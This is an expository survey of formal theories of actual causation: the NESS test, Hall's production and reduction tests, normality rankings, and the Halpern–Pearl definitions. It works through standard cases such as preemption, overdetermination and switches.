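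1. C = c and W together are sufficient for E = e.
2. W alone is not sufficient for E = e.

W can be empty. Finally, C = c NESS-causes E = e if a chain of direct NESS-causes leads from one to the other.

The example with two fires takes only one step. In Y = X1 ∨ X2, the northern fire (X1 = 1) is sufficient for Y = 1 whether or not the southern fire burns, while the empty set is not sufficient. The northern fire is therefore a cause, and so is the southern one by the same reasoning. If there are three fires and it takes two to destroy the house, W contains one of the fires other than the one being tested. All three fires are causes, because any two are sufficient and one alone is not.

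For the rocks, the equations were SH = ST, BH = BT ∧ ¬SH and BS = SH ∨ BH. Suzy's throw is linked to the shattering in two steps:

1. ST = 1 is sufficient for SH = 1, and the empty set is not.
2. SH = 1 is sufficient for BS = 1, and the empty set is not.

Billy's throw could affect the bottle only through BH, which was 0. His throw did not help make BH = 0, since Suzy's hit was sufficient for that by itself, and BH = 0 did not help make the bottle shatter. No chain starts from his throw, so it is not a cause.

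Neither calculation requires knowing what would have happened if Suzy had not thrown. Her two steps would be the same if Billy had stayed at home, just as the northern fire's single step would be the same without the southern fire.

The result for Billy depends on the model. With the simpler equation BS = ST ∨ BT, his throw would count as a cause too. The detailed model avoids this by including Suzy's hit in the equation for Billy's hit, but Beckers objects that her rock is not part of the mechanism by which his rock hits things. When Billy throws alone in this model, BH = 1 because BT = 1 and SH = 0, so Suzy's not throwing becomes a NESS-cause of the shattering, which Beckers calls unacceptable.

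Beckers had earlier proposed using time instead. He replaces the two hits with variables SA and BA, for each rock's arrival at the bottle's location, and writes BS = SA ∨ BA. At each step, the facts sufficient for an effect must be in place by the time the effect occurs. Billy's rock arrived after the bottle had shattered, so his throw did not produce the shattering. If the rocks had arrived at the same time, both throws would have produced it.

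### Omissions and double prevention

An omission cannot produce anything in Hall's sense, because the sets in his definition contain only events that occurred. Nothing can produce an omission either. If a world in which nothing happens stays that way, the empty set is sufficient for any omission, so no event can belong to a minimally sufficient set for one. The watchman's failure to ring the alarm therefore did not help to produce the loss of the house. Hall can reply that the loss depended on that failure, and that dependence is his other kind of causation. But anyone who used production as the only test would have to say that neither the watchman nor Billy the escort was a cause.

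The NESS test includes both. Let A = 1 mean that Suzy flies towards the target, B = 1 that the enemy pilot is in the air, C = 1 that Billy shoots the enemy pilot down, D = 1 that the enemy pilot shoots Suzy down, and E = 1 that Suzy bombs the target. Then D = B ∧ ¬C and E = A ∧ ¬D. C = 1 is sufficient for D = 0. A = 1 and D = 0 are together sufficient for E = 1, but A = 1 alone is not. The NESS test allows this chain even though it passes through an attack that did not happen. Beckers shows that whenever an outcome depends on an act, the act is a NESS-cause of it.

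Allowing omissions also makes the verdict less sensitive to how detailed the description is. Hall describes a device that triggers an event only if it receives signals from both C and D, so each signal seems to help produce the event. Inside the device, C's signal would trigger the event by itself if it did not also activate a part that blocks the event. D's signal switches off that part, so at this level of detail D is only a double preventer. Hall concludes that whether D is a producer depends on the level of description. Beckers avoids this conclusion with a later version of production that allows omissions in the chain, so that D is a producer on either description.

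A drawback of the NESS test is that it combines dependence with transitivity, the two theses that made the alarm clock a cause of the bombing. The alarm put the pilot in the air, his presence led Billy to shoot, the shot prevented the attack, and the absence of the attack allowed the bombing. Each step passes the test, so the alarm is a NESS-cause of the bombing. The boulder is likewise a NESS-cause of the hiker's survival, through her jump. On Hall's account of production, the alarm does not produce the bombing, because the chain breaks at the attack that never happened.

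Some cases of double prevention fit neither of Hall's concepts. Suppose a second escort would have shot down the enemy if Billy had not. The bombing no longer depends on Billy's shot, and his shot did not produce it, but Hall is still inclined to give him some credit. If the backup were an impenetrable shield around Suzy's plane rather than a second escort, Hall would find it a great strain to give Billy credit. He lists this as an unsolved problem. Under the NESS test, Billy gets credit in both cases, provided the shield is a variable in the model, because the absence of an attack was sufficient for Suzy's safety with or without the shield.

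### Switches as producers

Filipa's flip of the switch also counts as a cause of the room's brightness. S = 1 is sufficient for C1 = 1, which is sufficient for Y = 1, and in a neuron diagram all three neurons would fire. Lee and Bareinboim point out that a switch always passes the NESS test because it always belongs to some sufficient set. What would have happened on the other route does not affect the result, which is also why the test gives the usual verdict on Suzy.

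One reply is to accept the result, since the flip helped to light the right bulb and the bulb lit the room. Hall holds that anyone who objects that the room would have been bright anyway is talking about dependence. He also maintains that the counterexamples to transitivity that do not rest on dependence are only apparent. Beckers, by contrast, agrees with the usual verdict on switches and concludes that production is necessary for causation but not sufficient. His later definition, CNESS, adds a condition about what would have happened otherwise.

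It is difficult to reject the flip as a cause without also rejecting more familiar causes. In an example Mackie discusses, Smith and Jones commit a crime that the head of their organization would have sent others to commit if they had not. Mackie accepts that their actions caused the crime, although he notes that their absence would also have led to it. Similarly, the flip led to the room being bright, but its absence would have done so too. Beckers suggests that people judge such cases differently because some backups are more reliable than others. A railway track will almost certainly carry a train to its destination, but a boy who would have thrown a rock might have missed.

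## Hall's test with other events removed

Hall's two concepts left some cases unexplained, such as the bombing protected by two escorts. In 2007, Hall replaced them with a single definition. It applies the but-for test to the actual situation and, if that fails, to simpler versions in which fewer things happen. Defaults determine which versions are allowed. Hall used them because pairs of cases like the boulder and the broken window had persuaded Hall that equations alone are not enough.

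### The fires and the antidote

Halpern and Hitchcock's *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) discusses a case with the same equation as the two fires. An assassin has a lethal poison but decides at the last minute not to put it in the victim's coffee. A bodyguard adds an antidote, which would have neutralized the poison if there had been any. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. Let X1 = 1 mean that the assassin leaves out the poison, X2 = 1 that the bodyguard adds the antidote, and Y = 1 that the victim survives. Then

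Y = X1 ∨ X2

and all three variables are 1, exactly as for the fires. It seems reasonable to call each fire a cause of the loss of the house, but most people would deny that the antidote caused the victim to survive. Any definition that uses only the equations and the actual values has to treat the antidote and the fires alike. The NESS test, for example, counts the antidote as a cause because it was sufficient for survival.

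The two cases have different defaults. A fire deviates from the normal state of a house, whereas coffee normally contains no poison.

A more detailed model can also separate the cases. Let Z = 1 mean that the coffee contains poison, and N = 1 that the antidote neutralizes it. Then N = Z ∧ X2 and Y = ¬Z ∨ N. In this model, the antidote can help the victim only by neutralizing poison, which it never did, so even the NESS test doesn't count it as a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock call this solution "arguably preferable", which makes the antidote weaker evidence for defaults than it first appears. The boulder and the window are better evidence, since their models already include the intermediate steps and still match.

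### Reductions

Hall calls the simpler versions reductions. A reduction is a variant of the actual situation in which every variable has either its actual value or its default value. To look for one, we change one or more of the variables whose values come from outside the model, then recompute the rest. If any variable ends up with a value that is neither actual nor default, something new has happened and the variant is not a reduction.

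As Beckers quotes the definition, C is a cause of E if either of these conditions holds:

1. E depends on C in the actual situation.
2. There is a reduction in which C and E still occur and E depends on C.

All the equations still hold in a reduction, so a reduction describes something that could have happened under the same laws. This requirement is stricter than one that lets us stipulate that Billy's rock doesn't hit the bottle while we remove Suzy's throw. Removing C for the but-for test is an ordinary intervention, from which new events may follow.

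In the two-fire case, removing the southern fire gives a reduction, because the northern fire still burns and the house still burns down. In this reduction, the house would have survived without the northern fire, so the northern fire is a cause. The southern fire is a cause by the same reasoning. If there are three fires and it takes two to destroy the house, removing any one makes the destruction depend on each of the other two, so all three are causes.

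By contrast, the antidote is not a cause of survival under this test. Survival would depend on the antidote only if we added poison, but the absence of poison is both the actual and the default value, so no reduction contains any poison.

Hall thinks the right verdict in symmetric overdetermination is unclear, so he does not base his argument on the fires. Andreas and Günther are also cautious, writing that when two rocks hit a window together, each throw is "arguably" a cause.

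### Preemption, double prevention and switches

In the example of the two aggrieved people, the equations were D = C, B = A ∧ ¬C and E = B ∨ D. Setting A = 0 removes the grievance of the person who stayed at home. The man still throws his rock and the window still breaks. If his grievance, C, were also removed, the window would survive, so C is a cause.

Testing A requires removing C instead. But then B = 1 ∧ 1 = 1, so the other person throws a rock. She did not actually throw one, and throwing is not her default, so this is not a reduction. No other reduction makes the breakage depend on A, so A is not a cause.

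This test again counts Suzy's throw, but not Billy's, as a cause of the shattering. Removing Billy's throw leaves Suzy's throw and the shattering in place, and the shattering then depends on her throw. Removing Suzy's throw makes Billy's rock hit the bottle, which is a new event, so his throw is not a cause. As with the NESS test, this result relies on including a variable for Billy's hit. Beckers considers Hall's own model of late preemption problematic.

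The definition also handles the case with two escorts. If the second escort's presence is a deviation, we can remove it, and the bombing then depends on Billy's shot at the enemy pilot. The alarm clock that woke the pilot is not a cause of the bombing, although it passes the NESS test. Without the alarm there is no threat to Suzy, and the alarm would matter only if we removed Billy. But then the enemy would attack, which did not actually happen. Beckers reports that the 2007 definition matches Hall's earlier judgments on all the examples he compares, at least where those judgments were clear.

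For switches, we have to include the power as a variable. Let P = 1 mean that Phoebe turns on the power, so that C1 = P ∧ S, C2 = P ∧ ¬S and Y = C1 ∨ C2. To make the brightness depend on Filipa's flip, we would have to disable the left bulb. Turning off the power would do that, but it would also turn off the right bulb and so remove the brightness we are trying to explain. Turning on the power is therefore a cause, but the flip is not, because there is no suitable reduction for it.

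In the broken window case, the woman's grievance supports only the backup, so we can remove it without stopping the man's throw. In the lamp case, the power supports both routes. Beckers points out that this extra connection is the only difference between the neuron diagrams for early preemption and for a switch, and he does not think it should determine whether something is a cause.

### Details that change the verdict

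Beckers argues that the definition is too sensitive to irrelevant details. He adds two neurons, F and G, to the diagram for early preemption, where F depends on G and on A's not firing. These neurons seem irrelevant to whether C caused E. But removing A now makes F fire, when it actually did not, so removing A no longer gives a reduction. Beckers concludes that C no longer counts as a cause under the definition.

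This argument has a gap, because Hall allows several starting values to change at once. If we remove G along with A, F stays silent and C is still a cause. The objection does work if the outcome also requires G. Suppose a bus brings the rock thrower to his neighbour's street, and the other aggrieved person would have taken the same bus out of town if she had no grievance. Removing her grievance puts her on the bus, which is a new event. Removing the bus as well keeps the man from throwing his rock. No suitable reduction is left, so by Hall's test his grievance is not a cause of the breakage. It is a cause if the model leaves out her trip, yet a bus trip she never took should make no difference to who broke the window.

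Hitchcock (2009) replied to Hall in *Structural Equations and Causation: Six Counterexamples*. Perhaps the most damaging counterexample adds detail to a switch. According to Beckers, the added detail should not affect our judgment, but it creates a reduction in which the outcome depends on the switch.

The same thing can happen with the lamp. Suppose that someone screwed in the left bulb that morning, and that the model includes this as an event with the default value 0. If we remove this event, Filipa still flips the switch, the right bulb still lights and nothing new happens. But with no left bulb, the room would have been dark without her flip, so the flip now counts as a cause.

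Most backups depend on something that we could remove in this way. Hall cannot forbid removing things that matter only to the backup, because his definition identifies Suzy's throw as a cause by removing Billy's. He could reply that a working bulb is part of the lamp's default state. That would restore the usual verdict, but the verdict would then depend on a choice of defaults that the wiring does not determine.

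Hitchcock also gives a version of the two fires example that uses omissions. A patient will die unless he receives two doses of medicine, each held by a different doctor. Both doctors withhold their doses and he dies. One dose would not have saved him, so his death does not depend on either omission alone. To make it depend on the first doctor's omission, we would have to suppose that the second doctor gave her dose. But she did not give it, and if doing nothing is the default, giving it is not her default either. Hall's procedure therefore counts neither omission as a cause, although most people judge that both were.

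Beckers replies on Hall's behalf that the definition covers only events, so strictly it does not apply to omissions. But he adds that this matters little, because Hitchcock also has versions in which the candidate cause is an event. Suppose each doctor stops a nurse who is bringing one of the doses. If we remove the second doctor's interference, the second dose arrives, which is a new event. If we remove the second nurse too, the patient dies whatever the first doctor does. So the definition counts neither doctor as a cause, even though both acted. It therefore treats two people who each block part of a rescue differently from two people who each start a fire.

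### Ranking situations by normality

Halpern and Hitchcock use defaults differently. They begin with a Halpern–Pearl definition, which requires an imagined setting, called a witness, in which the outcome depends on the candidate cause. They then rank possible situations by how normal they are, and accept a witness only if it is at least as normal as the actual situation.

The ranking counts one situation as more normal than another if some of its variables have more typical values and none has a less typical value. If each situation is more typical in some respect, the two are usually incomparable, and an incomparable witness does not qualify.

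The witness for the northern fire is a situation with no fires and an intact house. This is more normal than what happened, so the fire is a cause. The witness for the antidote is a situation in which the assassin adds poison, the bodyguard adds no antidote and the victim dies. Leaving out the antidote is more typical than adding it, but adding poison is less typical than leaving it out, so the witness is incomparable with the actual situation and the antidote is not a cause. The assassin's change of heart has the same witness, so it is not a cause of the survival either. Halpern and Hitchcock do not find this especially counterintuitive.

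The ranking can also make both doctors causes. If doctors are supposed to give patients the medicine they need, a situation in which both do so and the patient lives is more normal than what actually happened.

Hall restricts the situation before we remove C, whereas Halpern and Hitchcock restrict it afterwards. As a result, Hall counts any event on which the outcome actually depended as a cause, but Halpern and Hitchcock can reject such an event if its absence would have been abnormal. For example, a fire depends on both a lit match and oxygen. A room without a lit match is normal, but a room without oxygen is not, so only the match is a cause under their definition. In a laboratory chamber normally kept free of oxygen, the oxygen can be a cause too.

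They also use the ranking to compare causes, and prefer the cause with the most normal witness. In an Irish case, *Regina v. Faulkner*, a lit match ignited a cask of rum aboard a ship, the ship burned, the insurer lost a large sum, and a ruined insurance executive killed himself. The suicide depended on the match only because there was rum nearby, more flammable material beyond it, an insurance policy and an unstable executive. The witness for the match must include all these unusual circumstances. The witness for the insurer's loss needs only the executive's instability, so the loss is the better cause. The same method could grade causes under Hall's definition.

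Critics can object that causation should not depend on what people consider normal. Halpern and Hitchcock quote Lewis, who dismissed singling out one cause as "invidious discrimination", and Hall's egalitarian sense of "cause" includes the oxygen in the air. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the equations are objective and that the ranking does not change them. They think judgments of actual causation have a more specialized purpose, which is to assign responsibility after the event and help identify what to correct. On this view it makes sense to name the match rather than the oxygen, but someone who wants a complete list of causes will still need a different definition.

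### Defaults for conduct

Both approaches require a standard of normal conduct when a variable represents what someone did. Doing nothing is the obvious candidate, but it is not always clear what counts as doing nothing. Halpern and Hitchcock ask whether someone who survives poison gas by holding her breath has done something or merely failed to breathe.

People disagree about whether an omission is a cause even when it is clear that someone did nothing. In an example from Halpern and Hitchcock, a homeowner goes on holiday in hot, dry weather, a neighbour does not water the homeowner's flowers, and the flowers die. Some philosophers deny that the neighbour's omission was a cause, some consider it a full cause, and others give it a secondary status. Sarah McGrath holds that it depends on whether the neighbour was supposed to water the flowers. Halpern and Hitchcock show that a suitable ranking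 can represent each of these views. Everyone accepts the same equation for the flowers, so the ranking helps to locate the disagreement, but it cannot show who is right.

Usual conduct and required conduct can also differ. If the neighbour had promised to water the flowers but everyone knew she was unreliable, her failure would be typical of her but would still break a promise. Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that people would blame her just as much but would be less inclined to call her the cause, because the homeowner chose someone unreliable. They leave this question to experiments and further argument, but they insist that a choice of defaults needs reasons. A lawyer who argues that a defendant caused some harm, for instance, would have to defend the standard of normal conduct used in the argument. That standard must also be independent of the verdict about causation. A rule such as "don't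 cause problems" would not help, because we would have to know what caused the problem before we could tell whether anyone had broken the rule.

Machines raise the same difficulty, because their default could be either their resting state or the way they are supposed to work. Suppose it takes two sprinklers to put out a fire, and neither turns on. If the default is for a sprinkler to stay off, Hall's test counts neither failure as a cause of the building's loss, just as it excluded the two doctors. If the default is to spray water during a fire, we can suppose that the second sprinkler worked. The building would still have burned down, but it would have survived if the first had worked too, so the first sprinkler's failure is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is the second's. An insurer and a manufacturer who disagree about what the sprinklers were supposed to do could therefore disagree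 about what caused the loss, even if they agree on everything that happened.

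## The Halpern–Pearl definitions

Hall's test is to remove events and then consider what would have happened without the candidate cause. Another approach leaves the events in place but holds some of the surrounding facts fixed, such as that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. Hitchcock (2001) built a definition on this idea in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl were developing a similar definition at the same time, and it now has three versions, from 2001, 2005 and 2015.

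### Hitchcock's active routes

A route from one variable to another is a series of variables in which each appears in the equation for the next. To test a route, Hitchcock holds the variables on other routes between the same two ends at their actual values, changes the candidate cause, and recomputes the rest. The route is active if the outcome changes. C caused E if an active route leads from C to E in an appropriate model.

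In Hitchcock's main example, a trainee assassin shoots a victim while a supervisor stands by, ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The death does not depend on the trainee's shot, because the supervisor would have shot otherwise. But the supervisor did not in fact shoot, and if we hold that fixed, the victim would have lived without the trainee's shot. Hitchcock's test therefore counts the shot as a cause. Lewis's 1973 theory does too, through a chain of dependence, but unlike Hitchcock's test it requires us to imagine the bullet vanishing in mid-air and to assume that causation is transitive.

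One route from Suzy's throw to the shattering is ST → SH → BS, and the only variable to freeze is BH. With BH held at 0, the shattering depends on her throw, so the route is active and her throw is a cause. Billy's throw has only one route to the shattering, so there is nothing to freeze. The bottle would shatter even if he didn't throw, so his throw is not a cause.

Neither fire is a cause under the test. The northern fire affects the house only directly, and the house would still burn down without it. Freezing the southern fire at its actual value of 1 does not change this. The same reasoning applies to the southern fire.

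Hitchcock's remedy allows variables off the route to take some values they did not actually have. A setting of these variables is in the route's "redundancy range" if, with the candidate cause still in place, it does not change the rest of the route. Putting out the southern fire qualifies because the northern fire still destroys the house. With the southern fire out, the loss depends on the northern fire, so the route is "weakly active". Hitchcock grants that this version is less intuitive and less well motivated than the original, which he uses for the rest of his paper.

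Both versions have trouble with a case in which a single spark starts both fires. The house would have survived without the spark, so the spark passes even the but-for test. Yet neither route from the spark to the loss is active, because if we hold the other fire fixed as burning, the house is destroyed with or without the spark. Halpern (2015) uses a case of this form in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* to argue against testing one route at a time.

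The redundancy range solves that problem but is too strict in another way, as an example from Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* (2005) shows. Two people vote for a measure that needs only one vote, and a machine counts the votes. Removing the second vote changes the machine's total from 2 to 1. The total is a step between the first vote and the result, so this change is outside the redundancy range and neither voter is a cause. If the model omits the machine, both voters are causes. Halpern and Pearl therefore require only that the outcome stay the same, and let the steps leading to it vary.

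### The three versions

Halpern and Pearl's definitions apply to a set of events, written X = x, which may have only one member. X = x is a cause of E if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: X = x and E both actually occurred.
- AC2: there is a suitable witness, a setting in which E depends on X = x.
- AC3: no smaller set taken from X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC3 removes irrelevant additions, such as the passing cyclist in the group with the two fires.

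The versions differ over AC2:

- 2001: Divide the variables in the model into two groups, Z and W, with X in Z. There must be alternative values x′ for X, and some values w for W, that pass two tests. (a) With X = x′ and W = w, E does not occur. (b) With X = x and W = w, E does occur, even if we also return any of the variables in Z to their actual values.
- 2005: The same, but E must also occur in test (b) if we set only some of the variables in W to their values in w and leave the others alone.
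- 2015: W can contain any variables outside X, but w must consist of their actual values. With X = x′ and W = w, E does not occur. There is no test (b).

Halpern and Pearl intend Z to contain the process by which X brings about E, and W to contain everything else. Test (a) is the but-for test under special circumstances, and test (b) rules out circumstances that interfere with the process. They think test (a) captures some of what Hall meant by dependence and test (b) some of what he meant by production, so that one definition can serve for both concepts.

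Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, we can show that Suzy's throw is a cause by supposing that Billy did not throw, since the shattering then depends on her throw. If we instead suppose that Suzy did not throw, test (b) lets us return BH to its actual value of 0. Billy then throws, but his rock does not hit and the bottle survives, so his throw fails the test and does not count as a cause.

Under the 2015 version, we cannot remove Billy's throw, because he did throw. But we can still hold BH at 0, as Hitchcock did, which again makes Suzy's throw a cause. Holding variables fixed does not make Billy's throw a cause, since Suzy's rock shatters the bottle whether or not he throws.

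All three versions also count Billy's shot as a cause of the bombing when Suzy has two escorts. The second escort did not fire, and if we hold that fixed, the bombing depends on Billy's shot.

### Why the definition changed

Mark Hopkins and Pearl found the problem that led to the 2005 version. Their example has two ways for a prisoner to die. Either A loads a gun and B fires it, or C loads and fires another gun:

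D = (A ∧ B) ∨ C

In the actual case, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C does, so A = 1, B = 0, C = 1 and D = 1. Clearly C killed the prisoner and A did not. But the 2001 version counts A's loading the gun as a cause, because it lets us suppose that B shot and C did not, and in that setting the death depends on whether A loaded the gun. Hitchcock's redundancy range gives the same result.

The 2005 version avoids this by requiring the death to follow even if we make only some of the changes. If we remove C's shot and leave B as he was, the prisoner lives, so A fails test (b).

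The revision left other counterexamples unresolved. In one from Brad Weslake, a lamp has three switches, each with positions −1, 0 and 1, and it lights if at least two switches are in the same position. Switch A is at 1, and B and C are at −1. A matches neither of the others and seems to have nothing to do with the light. But if B had been at 1, the light would have depended on A, so the 2005 version counts A's position as a cause.

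Jonathan Livengood found a similar problem with elections. If a candidate wins by 17 votes to 2, the two votes for the loser are not causes of the victory. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, however, those votes become causes if there is also a third candidate who gets no votes. In the witness, eight of the winner's supporters vote for the third candidate instead, which makes the count 9–8–2. If one of the loser's two supporters also switched to the third candidate, the result would be a tie, so that person's actual vote counts as a cause of the victory.

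In both cases, the trouble comes from imagining that other people or things behaved differently. Halpern observes that when we argue that Suzy shattered the bottle, we point to what actually happened: her rock hit it and Billy's did not. He therefore allows surrounding variables to be held fixed only at their actual values. This also makes test (b) unnecessary, because if X and W both have their actual values, the situation is the actual one, where E occurred.

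The gun-loader, switch A and the loser's supporters are no longer causes. Anything that passes the but-for test is still a cause under every version, so the versions agree about ordinary cases.

### Two fires and eleven votes

For the two fires, the equation was Y = X1 ∨ X2, with every variable at 1. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, we test the northern fire by putting X2 in W and setting it to 0:

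- (a) X1 = 0 and X2 = 0 give Y = 0.
- (b) X1 = 1 and X2 = 0 give Y = 1. Leaving X2 at 1, as the 2005 version also requires, gives Y = 1 again.

The northern fire is a cause, and so is the southern fire by the same reasoning. The two fires together are not a further cause, because AC3 rules out a set if one of its members is a cause on its own.

Under the 2015 version, X2 must stay at 1 when we test the northern fire alone, so Y = 0 ∨ 1 = 1 even without that fire. The northern fire is therefore not a cause, and by the same reasoning neither is the southern fire. The two fires together are the cause, because setting X1 = 0 and X2 = 0 gives Y = 0 and neither fire is a cause alone. Halpern calls each fire part of a cause.

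A joint cause of this kind must be minimal, which means that it fails the test if we drop any member. This resembles the earlier proposal to apply the but-for test to groups, but unlike that proposal, the 2015 version distinguishes a cause from a backup. Suzy's and Billy's throws would pass as a group, but Suzy's throw also passes alone once we hold BH at 0, so the group is not minimal and Billy's throw is not part of any cause.

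With more people, there can be many joint causes. Suppose eleven people all vote for the same one of two candidates. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, each voter is a cause of the victory. In the witness for a given voter, five of the others switch to the losing candidate, so the original winner wins 6–5 with that voter's support and loses 5–6 without it.

Under the 2015 version, those five have to vote as they did. The winner still wins 10–1 if one voter changes sides, and 6–5 if five do. It takes six to change the result, so any six voters form a minimal joint cause. There are 462 such sets, and each voter belongs to 252 of them. All eleven together are not a cause, because five of them are unnecessary.

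A joint cause consists of the acts that would all have had to be different to prevent the outcome. These may differ from the acts that would have been enough to produce it. In McDonnell's firing squad of eight, any one shot was enough to kill, but the only joint cause of the death is all eight shots together.

### What "part of a cause" means for one agent

This vocabulary distinguishes cases that the earlier versions treat alike. All three versions call each fire a cause if both were needed to destroy the house, but only the 2015 version calls each fire part of a cause if either was enough. It also distinguishes a 6–5 vote, in which each of the six is a cause, from an 11–0 vote, in which each of the eleven is only part of one. Measures of responsibility can draw the same distinction by counting how many changes it would take before the result depended on a given voter. Halpern accepts that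 one could see it as an advantage of the earlier versions that they simply call each fire a cause.

The 2015 version gives a less direct answer about any one agent. If two people working separately had lit the two fires, neither would be a cause of the loss, although each would be part of one. Halpern suggests that what we call causes in everyday language often correspond to parts of causes. But if we count every part as a cause, we again get some unwanted causes. For example, suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in coffee that contains no poison. The antidote alone is not a cause of the victim's survival, because we must hold the absence of poison fixed. Yet the antidote and the assassin's decision to leave out the poison together form a cause, because we can change any fact inside the set we are testing and so can imagine the coffee poisoned.

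The same happens in an example that Halpern and Pearl credit to Eric Hiddleston. A machine severs Fred's finger, surgeons sew it back on, and a month later it works. Nobody would say the accident caused the finger to work. But suppose a loan shark might have been waiting outside the factory to cut off the finger for good, and the accident would have kept Fred out of his reach. No loan shark was there, so under the 2015 version the accident is not a cause by itself, but it is part of a cause that also includes the loan shark's absence.

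Other contributors are not even part of a cause. Dyrkolbotn imagines that Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. Bob would have lived without Julie's dose, so hers is a cause by itself. Any set that also includes Jane's dose is not minimal, so Jane's dose is not part of any cause. The same would be true even if she had given 99% of a lethal dose. If instead Jane gave 1% of a lethal dose and Julie gave 99%, Bob's death would depend on both doses, and Jane's would be a cause by itself.

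Jane's status also depends on what else Julie could have done. If Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, changing her act alone would not save Bob, because her half and Jane's would still make a lethal dose. Saving him would require changing both acts, so Jane becomes part of a cause. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why an option Julie did not take should settle whether Jane contributed. He concludes that "part of a cause" is a poor substitute for causal contribution.

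The earlier versions can have the same weakness. In one of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. If A could only have dumped 100 kilograms or nothing, B is not a cause under any version. If A could also have dumped 50, B is a cause under the 2001 and 2005 versions, because with 50 kilograms from A the fish would have died with B's pollution and survived without it. Halpern thinks the right answer is unclear and suggests using degrees of responsibility and blame to deal with B.

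### The problem of switches

Switches remain the usual objection to all these definitions. If we hold the left bulb off, Filipa's flip counts as a cause of the brightness under all three versions and under Hitchcock's definition.

Halpern and Pearl discuss Hall's version, in which an engineer flips a switch to send a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, and the tracks rejoin further on. If one variable represents which track the train takes, the flip does not cause the arrival, since the train arrives either way, but if each track has its own variable, the flip is a cause. They ask whether a change of representation can turn a non-cause into a cause, and answer, "It can and it should!" They reason that two variables represent the tracks as separate mechanisms, either of which might fail. If we take seriously the possibility that the left track is out of order, it is not so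 odd to call the switch a cause of the arrival.

The 2005 paper lets a modeller who does not take that possibility seriously exclude it, by listing the combinations of values that a witness may use. Halpern later excludes it by appealing to normality instead, because a train that fails to take the left track when the switch points left is less normal than what actually happened.

The 2015 version removes one form of the problem. Suppose the variables record whether each track is blocked, and neither is. The earlier versions count the flip as a cause of the arrival, because they allow us to suppose that the left track is blocked. A ranking by normality can rule this out. But if both tracks are blocked and the train does not arrive, the earlier versions count the flip as a cause of the failure, because they allow us to suppose that the left track is clear. The ranking does not rule this out,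 since a clear left track is more normal than the actual blocked one. The 2015 version avoids both results because it requires each track to stay as it actually was.

None of this fully solves the lamp example. If a single variable represents which bulb lights, the flip is no longer a cause, but neither is the lighting of the right bulb, because the room would have been just as bright with the left one lit. Excluding faulty bulbs has the same drawback. To show that the right bulb lit the room, we would suppose that it stays dark when the switch points to it, and it seems arbitrary to allow this supposition for the right bulb but not for the left.

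### Dependence on the choice of variables

Every verdict under these definitions is relative to a model. Halpern and Pearl call this "a feature of our model, not a bug", because it directs the argument to which model better represents the situation. They compare this to a lawyer showing that X's shot killed someone and Y's did not, perhaps by pointing out that the bullet entered from the left, where X was standing. The bullet's side of entry is a variable that would have had a different value if Y had been the killer. A model without any such variable cannot distinguish the two suspects, just as the equation BS = ST ∨ BT cannot distinguish Suzy from Billy.

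Halpern and Pearl think some disagreements about causes arise because the story is incomplete. When the sergeant and the major both order an advance, Lewis thought it clear that only the major's order was a cause. Halpern and Pearl think both orders are causes in the simplest model. But the original story does not specify how the soldiers decide which order to follow. If they first check whether the major has spoken and ignore the sergeant if he has, only the major's order is a cause. If they instead check whether the orders conflict and, finding no conflict, listen to the sergeant because he speaks more clearly, only the sergeant's order is a cause.

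This defence works less well when the story is complete. Halpern shows that one extra variable can change the result for two symmetrical causes. Applied to the fires, let B = 1 mean that the southern fire burns and the northern one does not:

B = ¬X1 ∧ X2
Y = X1 ∨ B

These equations give the same result as before for every combination of fires. But B is actually 0, and if we hold it there and remove the northern fire, the house survives. The northern fire is now a cause by itself, and the southern fire is not part of any cause. Adding variables for all three possibilities (only the northern fire, only the southern, or both) makes each fire a cause by itself. Halpern defends these results too, arguing that the added variables show what the modeller cares about. But an insurer who wanted to blame only the northern fire could then do so without stating anything false.

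Hitchcock gives three requirements for an appropriate model. It must not imply false counterfactuals, it must not treat events as cause and effect if they are not distinct, and it should leave out possibilities too remote to take seriously. The second requirement may exclude B, since the southern fire's burning alone is hardly a separate event from its burning. Hitchcock applies the requirements to a case from McDermott, in which a dog bites a terrorist's right hand, so he uses his left to push the button that sets off a bomb. With separate variables for the two hands, the bite can count as a cause of the explosion. Hitchcock replies that pushing the button with one hand or the other is a single event that could have happened in two ways, so it should have a single variable. One could say the same of a train taking one track or the other, but less easily of two separate bulbs.

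The third requirement depends more on judgment. Halpern and Pearl likewise say that the choice of model is ultimately subjective, although the modeller has to defend it.

Hall's objection does not depend on a badly chosen model. His models of the broken window and the boulder have the same equations and values. In both, the outcome disappears if we hold B at 0 and remove C. So if the thrower's grievance caused the window to break, the boulder caused the hiker to survive.

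Hitchcock had already considered the boulder in 2001. In his simplest model, which has variables only for the boulder's fall, the hiker's ducking and the hiker's survival, the fall is not a cause of the survival. It becomes one if he adds a variable for whether the boulder is a metre from the hiker's head. But to use that variable, we have to imagine the boulder reaching that point without having fallen, and Hitchcock considers this too far-fetched to belong in the model. In the window case, we only have to imagine the second person staying at home, which is easy. This reasonably explains why we judge the cases differently, but accepting it means conceding much of what Hall claimed, because the difference lies in which possibilities we take seriously and not in the equations.

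Halpern makes a similar concession about a case built like one of Hall's, where this time the assassin does poison the coffee, but only because the bodyguard has already added the antidote. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so all three versions count the antidote as a cause of survival. Halpern agrees that this seems unreasonable and that no version can avoid it unless we also consider normality.

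### How hard the definitions are to compute

With n surrounding variables, there are 2ⁿ choices of which ones to hold fixed, so trying them all becomes impractical as n grows. Computer scientists classify such problems by how hard they are in the worst case. A problem is in the class NP if we can quickly check a proposed solution, and it is NP-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP.

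Halpern proved that deciding whether a single event is a cause under the 2015 version is NP-complete. We can check a proposed witness by recomputing the model once. For a set of events, we also have to confirm that no smaller subset would do. This makes the problem DP-complete, where DP is the class of problems that combine solving one NP problem with ruling out every solution to another.

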